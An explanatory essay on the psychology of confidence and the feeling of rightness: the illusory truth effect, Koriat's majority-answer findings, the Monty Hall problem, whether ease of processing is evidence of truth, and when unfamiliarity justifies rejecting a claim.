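How right an answer feels seems to depend on how quickly a person thinks of it. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long people took to enter an answer they had already thought of, and found no effect on how right it felt. Hard-to-read print doesn't seem to affect the feeling either. The chapter by Ackerman and Thompson cites evidence that such print doesn't make reasoning problems harder or make them seem harder, which fits the weak effects of print contrast on judged truth.

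A cue can also be informative. People feel less sure of their first answer when a problem suggests two conflicting answers, and such problems are harder than those that suggest only one.

Teaching people to use better cues has proved difficult. When researchers trained students to solve especially hard logic problems, the students became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

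### Whether people sense conflict in a first answer

The standard example of a misleading first answer is a puzzle about a bat and a ball, which Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) give in cents. The bat and ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat 105.

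People who answer 10 may sense that something is wrong and ignore it. Thompson and colleagues (2018) summarise studies by Wim De Neys in which reasoners were sensitive to a conflict between logic or probability and their beliefs, even when they answered according to belief. Ackerman and Thompson also report that people have a stronger feeling of error after a wrong answer to puzzles of this kind than after a right one. But participants in those experiments had no chance to correct themselves, so it isn't clear whether the feeling would have made them think again.

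*Conflict detection in dual-process theory* (Pennycook, 2011) questioned how general this sensitivity is. Much of the evidence came from problems in which a person is picked at random from a group of, say, 995 doctors and 5 nurses, but the person's description sounds like a nurse. People who answered "nurse" took longer than on problems without a conflict, as if the conflict had made them hesitate. Five experiments that varied the numbers in the group showed that the hesitation depended entirely on such extreme proportions. Few real situations are so lopsided, so people may often go with a stereotype without noticing any conflict.

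It is also uncertain what people are sensing. Some psychologists believe people have fast intuitions about logic. Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Logical Intuition Is Not Really About Logic*. If they are right, a feeling of conflict could come from some feature that often accompanies bad arguments, and would not show that a person had partly noticed the logical mistake.

People who get past the first answer that comes to mind seem to know more about their own performance than those who don't. Mata and colleagues argue that people who get past it are aware of both answers, while the others know only the first. Consistent with this, *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that in three of four studies, people who solved trick problems were even more confident about them than about similar problems without a trick, presumably because they had noticed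 the trap. Those who fell for the trick were overconfident. Being able to explain why the tempting answer is wrong is therefore better grounds for confidence than only feeling sure.

### Confidence from insight and repetition

People sometimes feel sure of one thing because of something else that happened at the same moment. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested this with statements in which one word was an anagram. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants solved the anagram, which often gave them a sudden feeling of insight, and then rated the truth of the whole statement.

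*Aha! moments give a "ring of truth" to completely unrelated statements* (Warren, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 participants gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagrams they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was especially large, at 0.63, when they reported an "Aha!" moment. Solving an anagram provides no evidence about whether, for example, lithium is the lightest metal. But Warren points out that insight usually comes with correct solutions, so people have some reason to trust the feeling in general.

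Laukkonen and colleagues then extended the finding to broader beliefs, such as the belief that people's core qualities are fixed. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* reports two experiments, one with 3,000 participants that included a direct replication and one with 1,564. Participants again rated the claims as truer when they had solved an anagram and felt an insight. In the second experiment, the effect appeared only when the claim and the insight came at the same time.

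Prior knowledge could account for part of these results. Someone who already suspects that lithium is very light will probably find it easier to unscramble "ithlium", and would have rated the statement as truer anyway. The timing result may not rule this out, because a claim can help someone solve an anagram only if they see the two together. Assigning the anagrams at random doesn't remove the problem, because participants still determine which ones they solve.

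Repetition can also raise people's confidence in their judgments. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed 29,490 judgments by 247 participants from three experiments. Participants first sorted trivia statements by topic. Ten minutes later, they judged a mixture of old and new statements true or false and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 6. After a week, they did the same with other statements.

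In the three experiments, confidence in repeated statements was 0.74, 0.75 and 0.62 points higher than confidence in new ones after ten minutes. After a week, the differences had shrunk to 0.27, 0.30 and 0.15. The differences were about as large for false statements as for true ones.

The researchers deliberately chose statements that most people would find hard to judge, such as "Bob Dylan works part-time as a winemaker". Participants knew too little for their confidence to follow the facts closely. The experiments show that repetition can make people more certain when they have almost nothing else to go on, which doesn't mean that confidence is always unrelated to truth.

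### Confidence and the majority's answer

In 1975, the psychologist Asher Koriat showed people pairs of opposites, such as *chou* and *mei*, from languages they had never heard of. They matched the words in each pair with English opposites, such as "beautiful" and "ugly", and were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% when they felt they were guessing wildly to 66% when they felt fairly sure.

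Koriat suspected that the participants were sensing which answer most people would find attractive. In that study the attractive answer was usually correct, so he ran another study with many word pairs for which most people guess wrong. On those pairs, people felt more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one students in Haifa answered 105 two-choice questions, including some that he expected most people to get wrong, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. He then grouped the questions by how the students had actually answered.

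| Majority's answer | Questions | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

(The article prints the two percentages for the first row the other way round, but it describes the students as underconfident on these questions, and its other totals agree with the order given here.)

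The correlation in the last column is gamma, which compares every right answer a student gave with every wrong one. If C is the number of pairs in which the student was more confident of the right answer, and D the number in which they were more confident of the wrong one, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

A gamma of 0.47 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in about 74% of the pairs, excluding ties. A gamma of −0.24 means that it did in only 38%, so a student who trusted the answer with higher confidence would have done worse than chance.

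Koriat found two cues that could explain this. Students chose the majority's answer faster, and they were more likely to repeat it when they answered the same questions again. Both were true whether the majority was right or wrong. Students also felt more confident in quick answers in all three groups of questions.

Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, develops the second cue into a model in which people are confident when the considerations that come to mind agree with each other. A simplified, invented example shows why confidence would then follow the majority. Suppose each person thinks of three considerations, each of which has a 70% chance of favouring answer A, and chooses whichever answer has more in its favour. The chance of choosing A is

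0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

All three considerations agree for 0.343 / 0.784 = 44% of the people who choose A, and for 0.027 / 0.216 = 12.5% of those who choose B. The majority therefore feels surer than the minority, whichever answer is correct.

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the same reversal in 16 experiments on several topics. Higher confidence went with correct answers on questions that more than half of people got right, but with wrong answers on questions that fewer than half got right. Koriat doesn't conclude that confidence is useless, since the majority is right on most everyday questions.

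In the 2008 data, people also seemed to sense more than which answer the majority preferred. Koriat compared 13 questions on which the majority was wrong with 13 on which an equally large majority was right. Confidence was higher for the majority's answer than for the minority's by 15.8 percentage points when the majority was right, but by only 4.8 when it was wrong. Some students may have slightly suspected that the popular answer was wrong, though not enough to make confidence in it lower than in the minority's answer.

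If nearly everyone finds a claim absurd, the strength of each person's feeling adds only a little evidence beyond their agreement. They may all feel sure because the same considerations came to mind.

### The Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others, and picks door 1. The host knows where the car is. He always opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, choosing at random if both have goats. This time he opens door 3. Should the contestant stay with door 1 or switch to door 2?

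Switching wins two times out of three, but most people's immediate answer is that it makes no difference. They reason that two doors remain and the car is equally likely to be behind either. The table shows what happens on average in 300 games in which the contestant picks door 1.

| Car is behind | Games | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
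| Door 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The host opens door 3 in 150 games. The car is behind door 1 in 50 of them and behind door 2 in the other 100, so the chance of winning by switching is 100/150, or two thirds. The two closed doors look alike, but the host could never have opened door 1, because the contestant had picked it. He left door 2 closed either by chance or because the car was there.

The result doesn't require the host to pick at random. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, the chance of winning by switching after he opens door 3 is

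1 / (1 + q)

This is two thirds when q is one half, and it is never below one half, so switching can't hurt.

The immediate answer would be correct in a slightly different game. Suppose the host doesn't know where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random. In 300 such games, he opens door 3 and finds a goat in 100. The car is behind door 1 in 50 of those and behind door 2 in the other 50, so the chances are equal. A person who says "half and half" in the original game is using a rule that works when the host chooses at random, and feels just as sure of it.

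When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem in *Parade* magazine in 1990, thousands of readers wrote in, many of them with doctorates, and most said she was wrong. Nobody measured their feelings of rightness, but people who write in to correct a columnist are presumably quite sure they are right. They were rejecting a true claim on intuition, or at least defending an intuitive rejection of it.

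Koriat's results suggest that confidence would be misleading in this problem, because the wrong answer comes quickly and most people give it. The error may also be harder to correct than the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Adding 10 and 110 gives a total that is visibly too high, but recounting the closed doors still gives two. Thinking for longer can therefore make a person more certain of the wrong answer.

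Playing the game with three cards is a better check. Over 30 rounds, someone who always switches should win about 20. A single round shows very little, because a player who stays will still win one time in three.

### Confidence in rejecting a claim and in accepting one

The experiments in *The illusory certainty* allow a direct comparison, because participants rated their confidence after answering "false" as well as "true". The table gives the differences after ten minutes, in points on the six-point scale, calculated from the published estimates.

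| Comparison | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" rather than "false", new statements | +0.26 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| "True" rather than "false", repeated statements | +0.65 | +0.51 | +0.74 |
| Repeated rather than new, when the answer was "false" | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.23 |
| Repeated rather than new, when the answer was "true" | +0.80 | +0.89 | +0.67 |

In two of the three experiments, people were more confident when they accepted a new statement than when they rejected one. In the third, there was almost no difference. Repetition made people more confident in both answers, but the increase was two to three times as large when they answered "true".

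The third row shows that people became surer of rejecting a statement after seeing it once before. Stump, Voss and Rummel warn that corrections could therefore backfire, making people who reject them more certain of their original belief. But a week later the increase had fallen to less than 0.1 points in all three experiments and was no longer significant. The participants also had no stake in the statements, so applying the result to vaccines or climate change, as the researchers do, is speculative.

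The difference in confidence between accepting and rejecting a statement may depend more on people's reasons for answering than on the answer itself. One of the statements was "Spanish is the official language in Angola". A participant who knows that the language is Portuguese can reject it with complete confidence. Another may answer "false" only because the statement seems unfamiliar, and would then have good reason to feel unsure. If most rejections of obscure trivia are based on unfamiliarity, their average confidence will be low.

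Rejecting a startling claim on instinct can feel different from this. Someone who rejects the absurd statements that Lacassagne and colleagues used, for example, is more like someone who knows that Angolans speak Portuguese.

A claim can also be hard to process but easy to judge. A listener may struggle to follow an account of an AI takeover and still think "nonsense" within a second. Since the feeling of rightness depends partly on how quickly an answer comes to mind, that verdict could feel right. However, people were less confident about new statements than about repeated ones, whichever answer they gave, and the chapter by Ackerman and Thompson cites a finding that unfamiliar terms in a reasoning problem weaken the feeling of rightness. These results suggest that someone who rejects a claim only because it is unfamiliar should feel hesitant about rejecting it.

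Trivia and logic puzzles cannot settle which of these effects is stronger for claims that people find outrageous. Researchers could test this by applying the two-response method to startling claims, half of them true, that participants had not met before. Participants would answer "true" or "false" at once, rate how right the answer felt and then reconsider. Researchers could then compare the ratings for rejected claims that were true with those for rejected claims that were false. If the ratings did not differ, a strong feeling of rightness would be no reason to trust a rejection.

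## Is ease of processing good evidence of truth?

A feeling that a claim is right is only as reliable as the cues that produce it, and ease of processing is one of the main ones. Cue validity is how well a cue such as ease separates true claims from false ones in a given environment. Reber and Unkelbach illustrate it with a 2002 study in which Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both cities. Foreign newspapers write more about large cities, so the name a German student recognises probably belongs to the larger one. Recognition fails as a cue to size for Chernobyl, which people recognise because of a nuclear accident.

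### The argument that ease justifies belief

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease is a valid cue to truth in much the same way. Their argument has four steps:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that is right more often than chance.
2. Statements a person has met before become easy to process, whether they are true or false.
3. Most of the statements a person meets are true.
4. Easy statements are therefore usually true, and people are justified in taking ease as a sign of truth.

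The first step adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. For example, a German student can rely on recognising the name San Diego to judge that it is a large city, without knowing that newspapers mention large cities more often.

The second and third steps go into Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how probable a claim is after a new observation:

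P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

The bar means "given", so P(easy | true) is the chance that a true statement is easy to process. If true and false statements become equally easy, P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) cancel out, leaving

P(true | easy) = P(true)

A statement that is easy to process is then as likely to be true as any other statement the person has met, so it is more likely to be true than false if most of those statements are true.

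Reber and Unkelbach next ask how often people would be right. They assume that 90% of easy statements are true and that people judge 60% of easy statements true. The 60% comes from an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, in which 71 students called 58.7% of repeated statements true. The 90% is only an illustration. Out of 100 statements, this gives:

| | Actually true | Actually false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
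| Judged true | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Judged false | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

People are right about 54 true statements and 4 false ones, so their accuracy is 58%. If p is the share of easy statements that are true and j is the share that people judge true, the general formula is

accuracy = pj + (1 − p)(1 − j) = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)(j − 0.5)

In the second version, people who lean towards "true" beat chance only if more than half of the easy statements are true. If only 30% were true, the same lean would make them right 46% of the time.

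### Whether beating chance is enough

Goldman required a reliable process to meet some high threshold of accuracy, while Reber and Unkelbach require only that it be right more than 50% of the time. In their example, someone who called every easy statement true would be right 90% of the time. They acknowledge this, but point out that people tend to vary their answers in such situations.

Ease also contributes little to accuracy in this calculation. A person who ignored ease and answered "true" at random 60% of the time would also be right 58% of the time. The gain over chance comes from leaning towards "true" where most statements are true. Ease cannot help a person tell true from false among statements they have already met if both kinds are equally easy to process.

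Ease could still help people tell statements they have encountered before from new ones, and the familiar statements may be true more often. But Reber and Unkelbach deliberately exclude new statements from their analysis. Their result therefore supports trusting previously encountered statements, in an honest environment, more than it supports trusting the feeling of ease itself.

They also treat accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth as equally bad. That is reasonable for trivia, but not for a claim that the building is on fire, because ignoring a true warning is much more dangerous than believing a false one.

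### Whether true and false claims become equally easy

In *Truth feels easy*, Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) tested whether true information feels easier than false information in five experiments with a total of 712 participants. People rated true statements as easier to read than false ones. A preregistered replication found the same difference, except for statements whose truth people didn't know. In other experiments, participants found correct calculations easier to read or listen to than incorrect ones. Ease was therefore associated with whether people believed a statement rather than whether it was true.

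This supports the argument's second step when people cannot already judge a statement. When they can, ease depends partly on what they already believe, so it isn't independent evidence. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and finds it hard to read because they doubt it. If they count the difficulty as a further reason for doubt and halve the odds, they end up at 1 to 8, or about 11%, without having learned anything.

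Reber and Unkelbach suggest that false statements may be harder to process because they fit less well with what a person has in memory, which would make ease a better cue to truth than their calculation assumes. They also argue that difficulty is a sign of incoherence and that incoherent statements can't all be true. But a conflict between a new claim and an old belief doesn't show which is false. The correct account of the Earth's orbit would fit badly with the beliefs of someone convinced that the sun circles the Earth.

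Whether ease of processing is good evidence of truth depends largely on where the ease comes from. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* distinguishes the ease of following a coherent, logically valid argument, which may deserve more trust, from the ease produced by repetition alone. People are poor at telling where ease comes from, so they tend to give both kinds the same weight.

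Simple wording may even be a slight sign of falsehood in news. Carrasco-Farré's 2022 comparison of more than 92,000 articles found that misinformation had simpler grammar and a 15% less varied vocabulary than articles from reliable sources, according to a post on the LSE blog. Reali (2025), in *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*, likewise found that fake news in Spanish took less mental effort to read. Results for other collections of claims are mixed, and a difference between kinds of publisher may not hold for single statements. Even so, there is little reason to expect plainly worded claims to be truer.

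### Whether most statements people meet are true

Reber and Unkelbach had no direct measurements for the third step, so they argue for it on general grounds. Speakers normally say what they believe. Encyclopedias contain few errors, and a comparison of Wikipedia with a professional cancer database found inaccuracies in under 2% of cases in both. There are also many more false answers to a question than true ones. The Great Pyramid has one present height but many plausible false ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often than any particular false one.

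An invented example shows how much this last point can matter. Suppose there are 10 possible true statements on a topic and 90 possible false ones, and a source picks one independently each time it speaks. If the source tells the truth only 25% of the time, it makes each true statement 2.5% of the time and each false one 0.83% of the time, so a given true statement is still three times as likely to come up as a given false one. Someone who hears a particular statement from this source once should give it a 25% chance of being true, rising to 50% after hearing it twice and 75% after three times.

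The calculation fails if the source keeps repeating the same falsehood, as an advertiser or a political campaign may do, or if later speakers are only passing on what the first one said. Repetition adds evidence when each speaker has separately checked the claim or chosen to make it.

More recent evidence mostly supports the third step for ordinary news. Orchinik (2024) says in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* that the news most Americans consume is overwhelmingly true. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* reports experiments by Fay and colleagues in which people mostly kept to the truth in the messages they wrote, even when trying to attract attention. The participants were mainly from Western, educated backgrounds and wrote in a controlled setting, without the incentives of a campaign.

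True statements can leave a false impression if they are unrepresentative. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people judged how common different causes of death were. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the media covered homicide far more. Even if every report of a murder was accurate, a reader who judged the two causes by how easily examples came to mind would have misjudged how common they were.

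### Doubting true news

If most claims people encounter are true, leaning towards belief should usually serve them well. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people judging news lean slightly towards disbelief. Their meta-analysis compares ratings of real news stories with ratings of stories that fact-checkers had found false. It covers 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries.

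Participants distinguished true stories from false ones well, rating the true ones as more accurate with an effect of 1.12, about three times the average effect of one repetition on judged truth. But they also doubted true stories more than they accepted false ones, with an effect of 0.32. On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true stories and 0.36 for false ones, so true stories were rated 0.40 too low on average and false ones 0.36 too high.

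That gap is small, but its effect depends on how many of the stories are true. Suppose a reader wrongly rejects 40% of true stories and wrongly accepts 36% of false ones. (This treats the average errors as if they were error rates, which they are not.) If 90 of every 100 stories are true, the reader rejects 36 true stories and accepts between 3 and 4 false ones. With that mix, a little less scepticism would correct many more errors than it would create.

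The scepticism may come partly from how researchers choose their stories. Most of the studies used falsehoods that fact-checking sites had selected. For three articles, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. In those studies, which had 10,170 American participants, people were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. People were also more sceptical of headlines with a picture than of plain text.

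Participants could tell true news from false far better than chance, even though nobody had made the true stories more familiar. To get their 58% figure, Reber and Unkelbach assume that a person has only ease of processing to go on. Someone who knows the subject or the outlet usually has better cues, and gains less from considering how easy the claim feels to process.

### Whether people adjust to a dishonest environment

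If people trust repeated statements because most of what they hear is true, they should trust them less where most statements are false. Unkelbach's reversal experiment showed that direct feedback can produce such a change. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, by Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, reports a more realistic test in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 participants.

Participants first saw 16 news headlines and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. For one group, 12 of the 16 were true, and for the other, 4 were. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Both groups had already seen six of these, three true and three false.

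The effect of repetition was much smaller in the group that had seen mostly false headlines. In a poster covering 4,966 participants, Orchinik and colleagues report an overall effect of 2.0 points and a difference of 1.5 points between the two environments. Most people in the mostly false environment showed no effect, and some seem to have believed headlines less because they had seen them before. With an average effect this close to zero, though, chance could account for many of these individual results.

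Half of the repeated headlines in the test were true in both groups, but 75% of the new ones were true in the mostly true environment and 25% in the mostly false one. Within the test, repetition was therefore a sign of falsehood in the mostly true environment and a sign of truth in the mostly false one, but participants relied on it in the opposite way. They seem to have judged how far to trust the source as a whole, without working out what repetition meant in the test. That is a sensible strategy if repeated headlines are true as often as the source's other headlines.

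A second experiment, with 2,484 participants, used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Repetition had a larger effect when people trusted the speaker, and trust predicted the effect better than any other measure the researchers compared. However, participants chose whom to trust, so trust may not have caused the larger effect.

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a similar adjustment in people's first reactions. Participants who saw mostly true headlines made more and faster errors on the rare false ones, and those who saw mostly false headlines did the same on the rare true ones. These habits persisted to some extent when the environment changed, so a person used to unreliable sources may keep dismissing claims too quickly after moving to a better one.

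People don't always adjust. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 participants saw 60 statements about invented products. For one group, 60% of the statements were labeled "Advertising" and 20% were labeled "Study". For the other group, these percentages were reversed. Repetition raised judged truth equally in both groups. Participants also did not rate the repeated advertising statements reliably lower than the other repeated statements (p = 0.052).

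A possible reason the two experiments conflict is that many participants in the headline experiment could probably see for themselves that most headlines were false. An advertisement for an unknown shampoo, by contrast, may be accurate, and a label is easy to forget. People may adjust their reliance on ease when they notice falsehoods but not when they only have reason to suspect them. If so, this reliance works best where falsehoods are rare or obvious.

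### What unfamiliarity shows

Even if all four steps held and justified people in believing statements that are easy to process, they would not justify disbelieving unfamiliar ones, as Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge. A full analysis would have to include every possible statement, most of which the person has never encountered.

In a footnote, Reber and Unkelbach give a reviewer's example of such an analysis. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a true statement has a 1/3 chance of being easy to process while a false one has a 1/1,000 chance. An easy statement then has only about a 25% chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach use the example to show that the answer depends heavily on which statements one counts.

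They don't work out what the same numbers imply about statements that are not easy. The rest of this calculation is therefore an extension of theirs. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. With the reviewer's numbers, the ratios are:

easy: (1/3) / (1/1,000) ≈ 333

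not easy: (2/3) / (999/1,000) ≈ 0.67

Ease of processing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 333, while its absence reduces them by only a third. The effects are so unequal because two thirds of true statements are also unfamiliar to a person, so unfamiliarity is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

The result changes if the person would almost certainly have met the claim were it true. Let h be the chance that they would already have met a true claim of this kind, and k the chance for a false one. For a person who has not met it, the likelihood ratio is

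(1 − h) / (1 − k)

If h is 95% and k is still 1/1,000, the ratio is about 0.05, so unfamiliarity cuts the odds that a claim is true to about a twentieth of what they were. The table shows how the two ratios change the probability that a claim is true, for several starting probabilities.

| Chance before considering unfamiliarity | After, if h is 1/3 | After, if h is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 4.8% |
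| 10% | 6.9% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 0.67% | 0.05% |

The ratio is never lower than 1 − h. If a person had only a 10% chance of having come across a true claim of this kind, not having come across it lowers the odds that it is true by at most a tenth, however strange the claim seems.

The figure of 333 for ease is far too high for most real claims. Nearly all possible falsehoods are statements nobody would make, which is why k is so small in the reviewer's example. A listener usually wants to compare a claim with other claims that people seriously put forward. If the listener had heard 1/3 of the true ones and 1/5 of the false ones, the ratio would be about 1.7 for a familiar claim and 0.83 for an unfamiliar one, neither of which is strong evidence.

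### When a person would have heard

Philosophers have studied the case in which h is high. *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg, 2011) examines the inference in its title. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* discusses Goldberg's account, in which such reasoning is reliable when the person has good "epistemic coverage" of the subject. Many arguments from silence are fallacies, but someone who follows the news and has not heard that the prime minister resigned last week can reasonably infer that it did not happen.

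Whether coverage is good enough depends on four steps: if the claim is true, someone has to find out, someone has to report it, the report has to reach this person, and the person has to remember it. For a resignation, the chances might be 99%, 99%, 98% and 99%, which makes h about 95%. For a discovery about soil bacteria, they might be 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which makes h 0.5%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how one unlikely step can make silence uninformative. A specialist in soil bacteria would have a much higher h for that discovery, so her surprise at it would be better evidence than a layman's.

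Time matters too. Never having heard of a resignation is strong evidence against one last week and almost none against one ten minutes ago.

### Predictions of events without precedent

Nobody can have reported an event that has not happened yet. But a person who has never heard of such an event may still reason from that, by asking whether one like it would have happened before and whether anyone would have predicted it.

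An event's absence from the record can be strong evidence against it if the conditions for it have existed for a long time. Suppose they have existed for 60 years, and someone claims that the event has a 5% chance of happening each year. If the claim were true, the chance of the event never having happened would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so its absence is about as strong evidence against the claim as hearing nothing is against a resignation. If the conditions have existed for only two years, the chance is 0.95², or about 90%, and the absence is hardly evidence at all. An AI takeover would require systems more capable than any that existed until recently, so its absence from history is weak evidence against it.

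How much a warning, or the lack of one, should change the odds of an event depends on how well people can foresee the event and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose a listener has a 25% chance of hearing a warning if the event is going to happen, and a 10% chance if it is not. Hearing no warning then multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83, while hearing one multiplies them by 2.5. If forecasters have no skill, both multipliers are 1.

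Familiarity is also a weaker sign of truth for predictions than for facts. People come across the right height of the Great Pyramid more often than any wrong one because somebody measured it and others copied the result. Nobody can yet check a prediction about the next century, so this process can't make correct predictions more familiar than wrong ones. The predictions people hear most often may be the ones that suit the speaker or resemble the present.

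Reber and Unkelbach make a related point about beliefs that a whole culture takes for granted. Their example is Christine de Pizan, whose 1405 work *The Book of the City of Ladies* argued for a larger role for women but assumed a monarchy throughout. They suggest that she would have been surprised to be asked whether monarchy was a good form of government. The example is imperfect, because she was born in Venice, a republic. Still, many of her readers would probably have found it strange to forecast that most of Europe would one day do without ruling monarchs, even though the forecast would have been correct.

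Most forecasts of unprecedented events are wrong, so a listener should start by giving them a low probability. But if someone has already put a prediction at 1% for that reason, its unfamiliarity shouldn't lower the figure much further. Unprecedented events are unfamiliar by nature, so the 1% already takes that into account.

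## When to override a gut rejection

Overriding a gut rejection means setting the feeling aside and giving the claim whatever probability the other evidence supports. For a strange claim, that may still be very low. Overriding makes sense when the feeling carries little information about whether the claim is true. How much it carries depends on what caused the feeling.

### Conditions for trusting an intuition

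Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
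2. The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

In one study, nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how they knew. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A quick judgment can therefore be sound even if the person can't give a reason for it.

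Share prices don't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Kahneman and Klein also rule out long-term political forecasts, on which experts have done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his hunches come true.

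People are often skilled at only some parts of their job. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

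People can't tell whether these conditions hold from how sure they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, correct and faulty intuitions feel the same, which fits the evidence on the feeling of rightness.

### A perpetual motion machine and a mountain clock

A physicist can dismiss a new design for a perpetual motion machine before finding the fault, because the design conflicts with a thoroughly tested law. She would reject a famous design just as quickly, so her judgment doesn't depend on the new one being unfamiliar.

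Someone with no training in physics might dismiss the true claim that time passes faster on a mountain than at sea level. A clock at 3,000 metres gains about 10 microseconds a year on one at sea level, and physicists have measured differences of this kind with atomic clocks. The layperson may feel that a lifetime of experience contradicts the claim, but no ordinary watch could have revealed such a small difference. So although the environment is regular, he has had no feedback on this question.

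Even experts can misapply a law of physics. In 2010, a wind-powered vehicle called Blackbird travelled directly downwind at 2.8 times the wind speed. Many people thought this was impossible, because a vehicle moving as fast as the wind feels no wind and seems to have no source of energy. In 2021, a physics professor bet $10,000 that it couldn't be done, and later conceded.

Blackbird's wheels turn a propeller that pushes air backwards. Suppose the wind blows at 5 metres per second and the vehicle travels at 6. Power is force times speed, so if turning the propeller slows the wheels with a force of 100 newtons, they supply

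100 × 6 = 600 watts

The air passes the vehicle at only 1 metre per second, so an ideal propeller needs much less power to push with the same force:

100 × 1 = 100 watts

The remaining power can cover losses and speed the vehicle up. On a windless day, the air would pass at 6 metres per second and both figures would be 600 watts, leaving nothing to overcome friction. The energy comes from the difference in speed between the air and the ground, so Blackbird doesn't break the law that rules out perpetual motion.

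### Four questions to ask about a rejection

These cases suggest four questions. The table shows what each answer justifies.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the verdict come from knowledge, rather than only from strangeness? | Keep the rejection, as firmly as the fact or principle behind it deserves | Don't override yet, since experience may still support the verdict |
| Would I have met this claim if it were true? | Keep the rejection, because not having met the claim is evidence against it | Give its strangeness almost no weight |
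| Have I had feedback on claims of this kind? | Trust the verdict as far as the record supports it, even without a stated reason | Give the feeling itself little weight |
| Does the verdict survive once the mechanism is explained? | Keep the rejection if a particular step fails | Override it, and judge the claim on the other evidence |

Imagining having heard a claim many times can help show whether we reject it because of what we know or because it sounds strange. The physicist would still reject the machine, whereas the layperson might well have accepted the mountain clock if he had learned about it at school. Naming a fact that conflicts with the claim also helps, but people can find such a fact after making up their minds, so they need to check that it rules the claim out, as the bet over Blackbird shows.

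The second question can give even a person with no relevant knowledge good reason to keep a rejection. Someone who knows no pharmacology can dismiss the claim that a cheap pill doubles people's memory, because they would almost certainly have heard of the pill if it worked.

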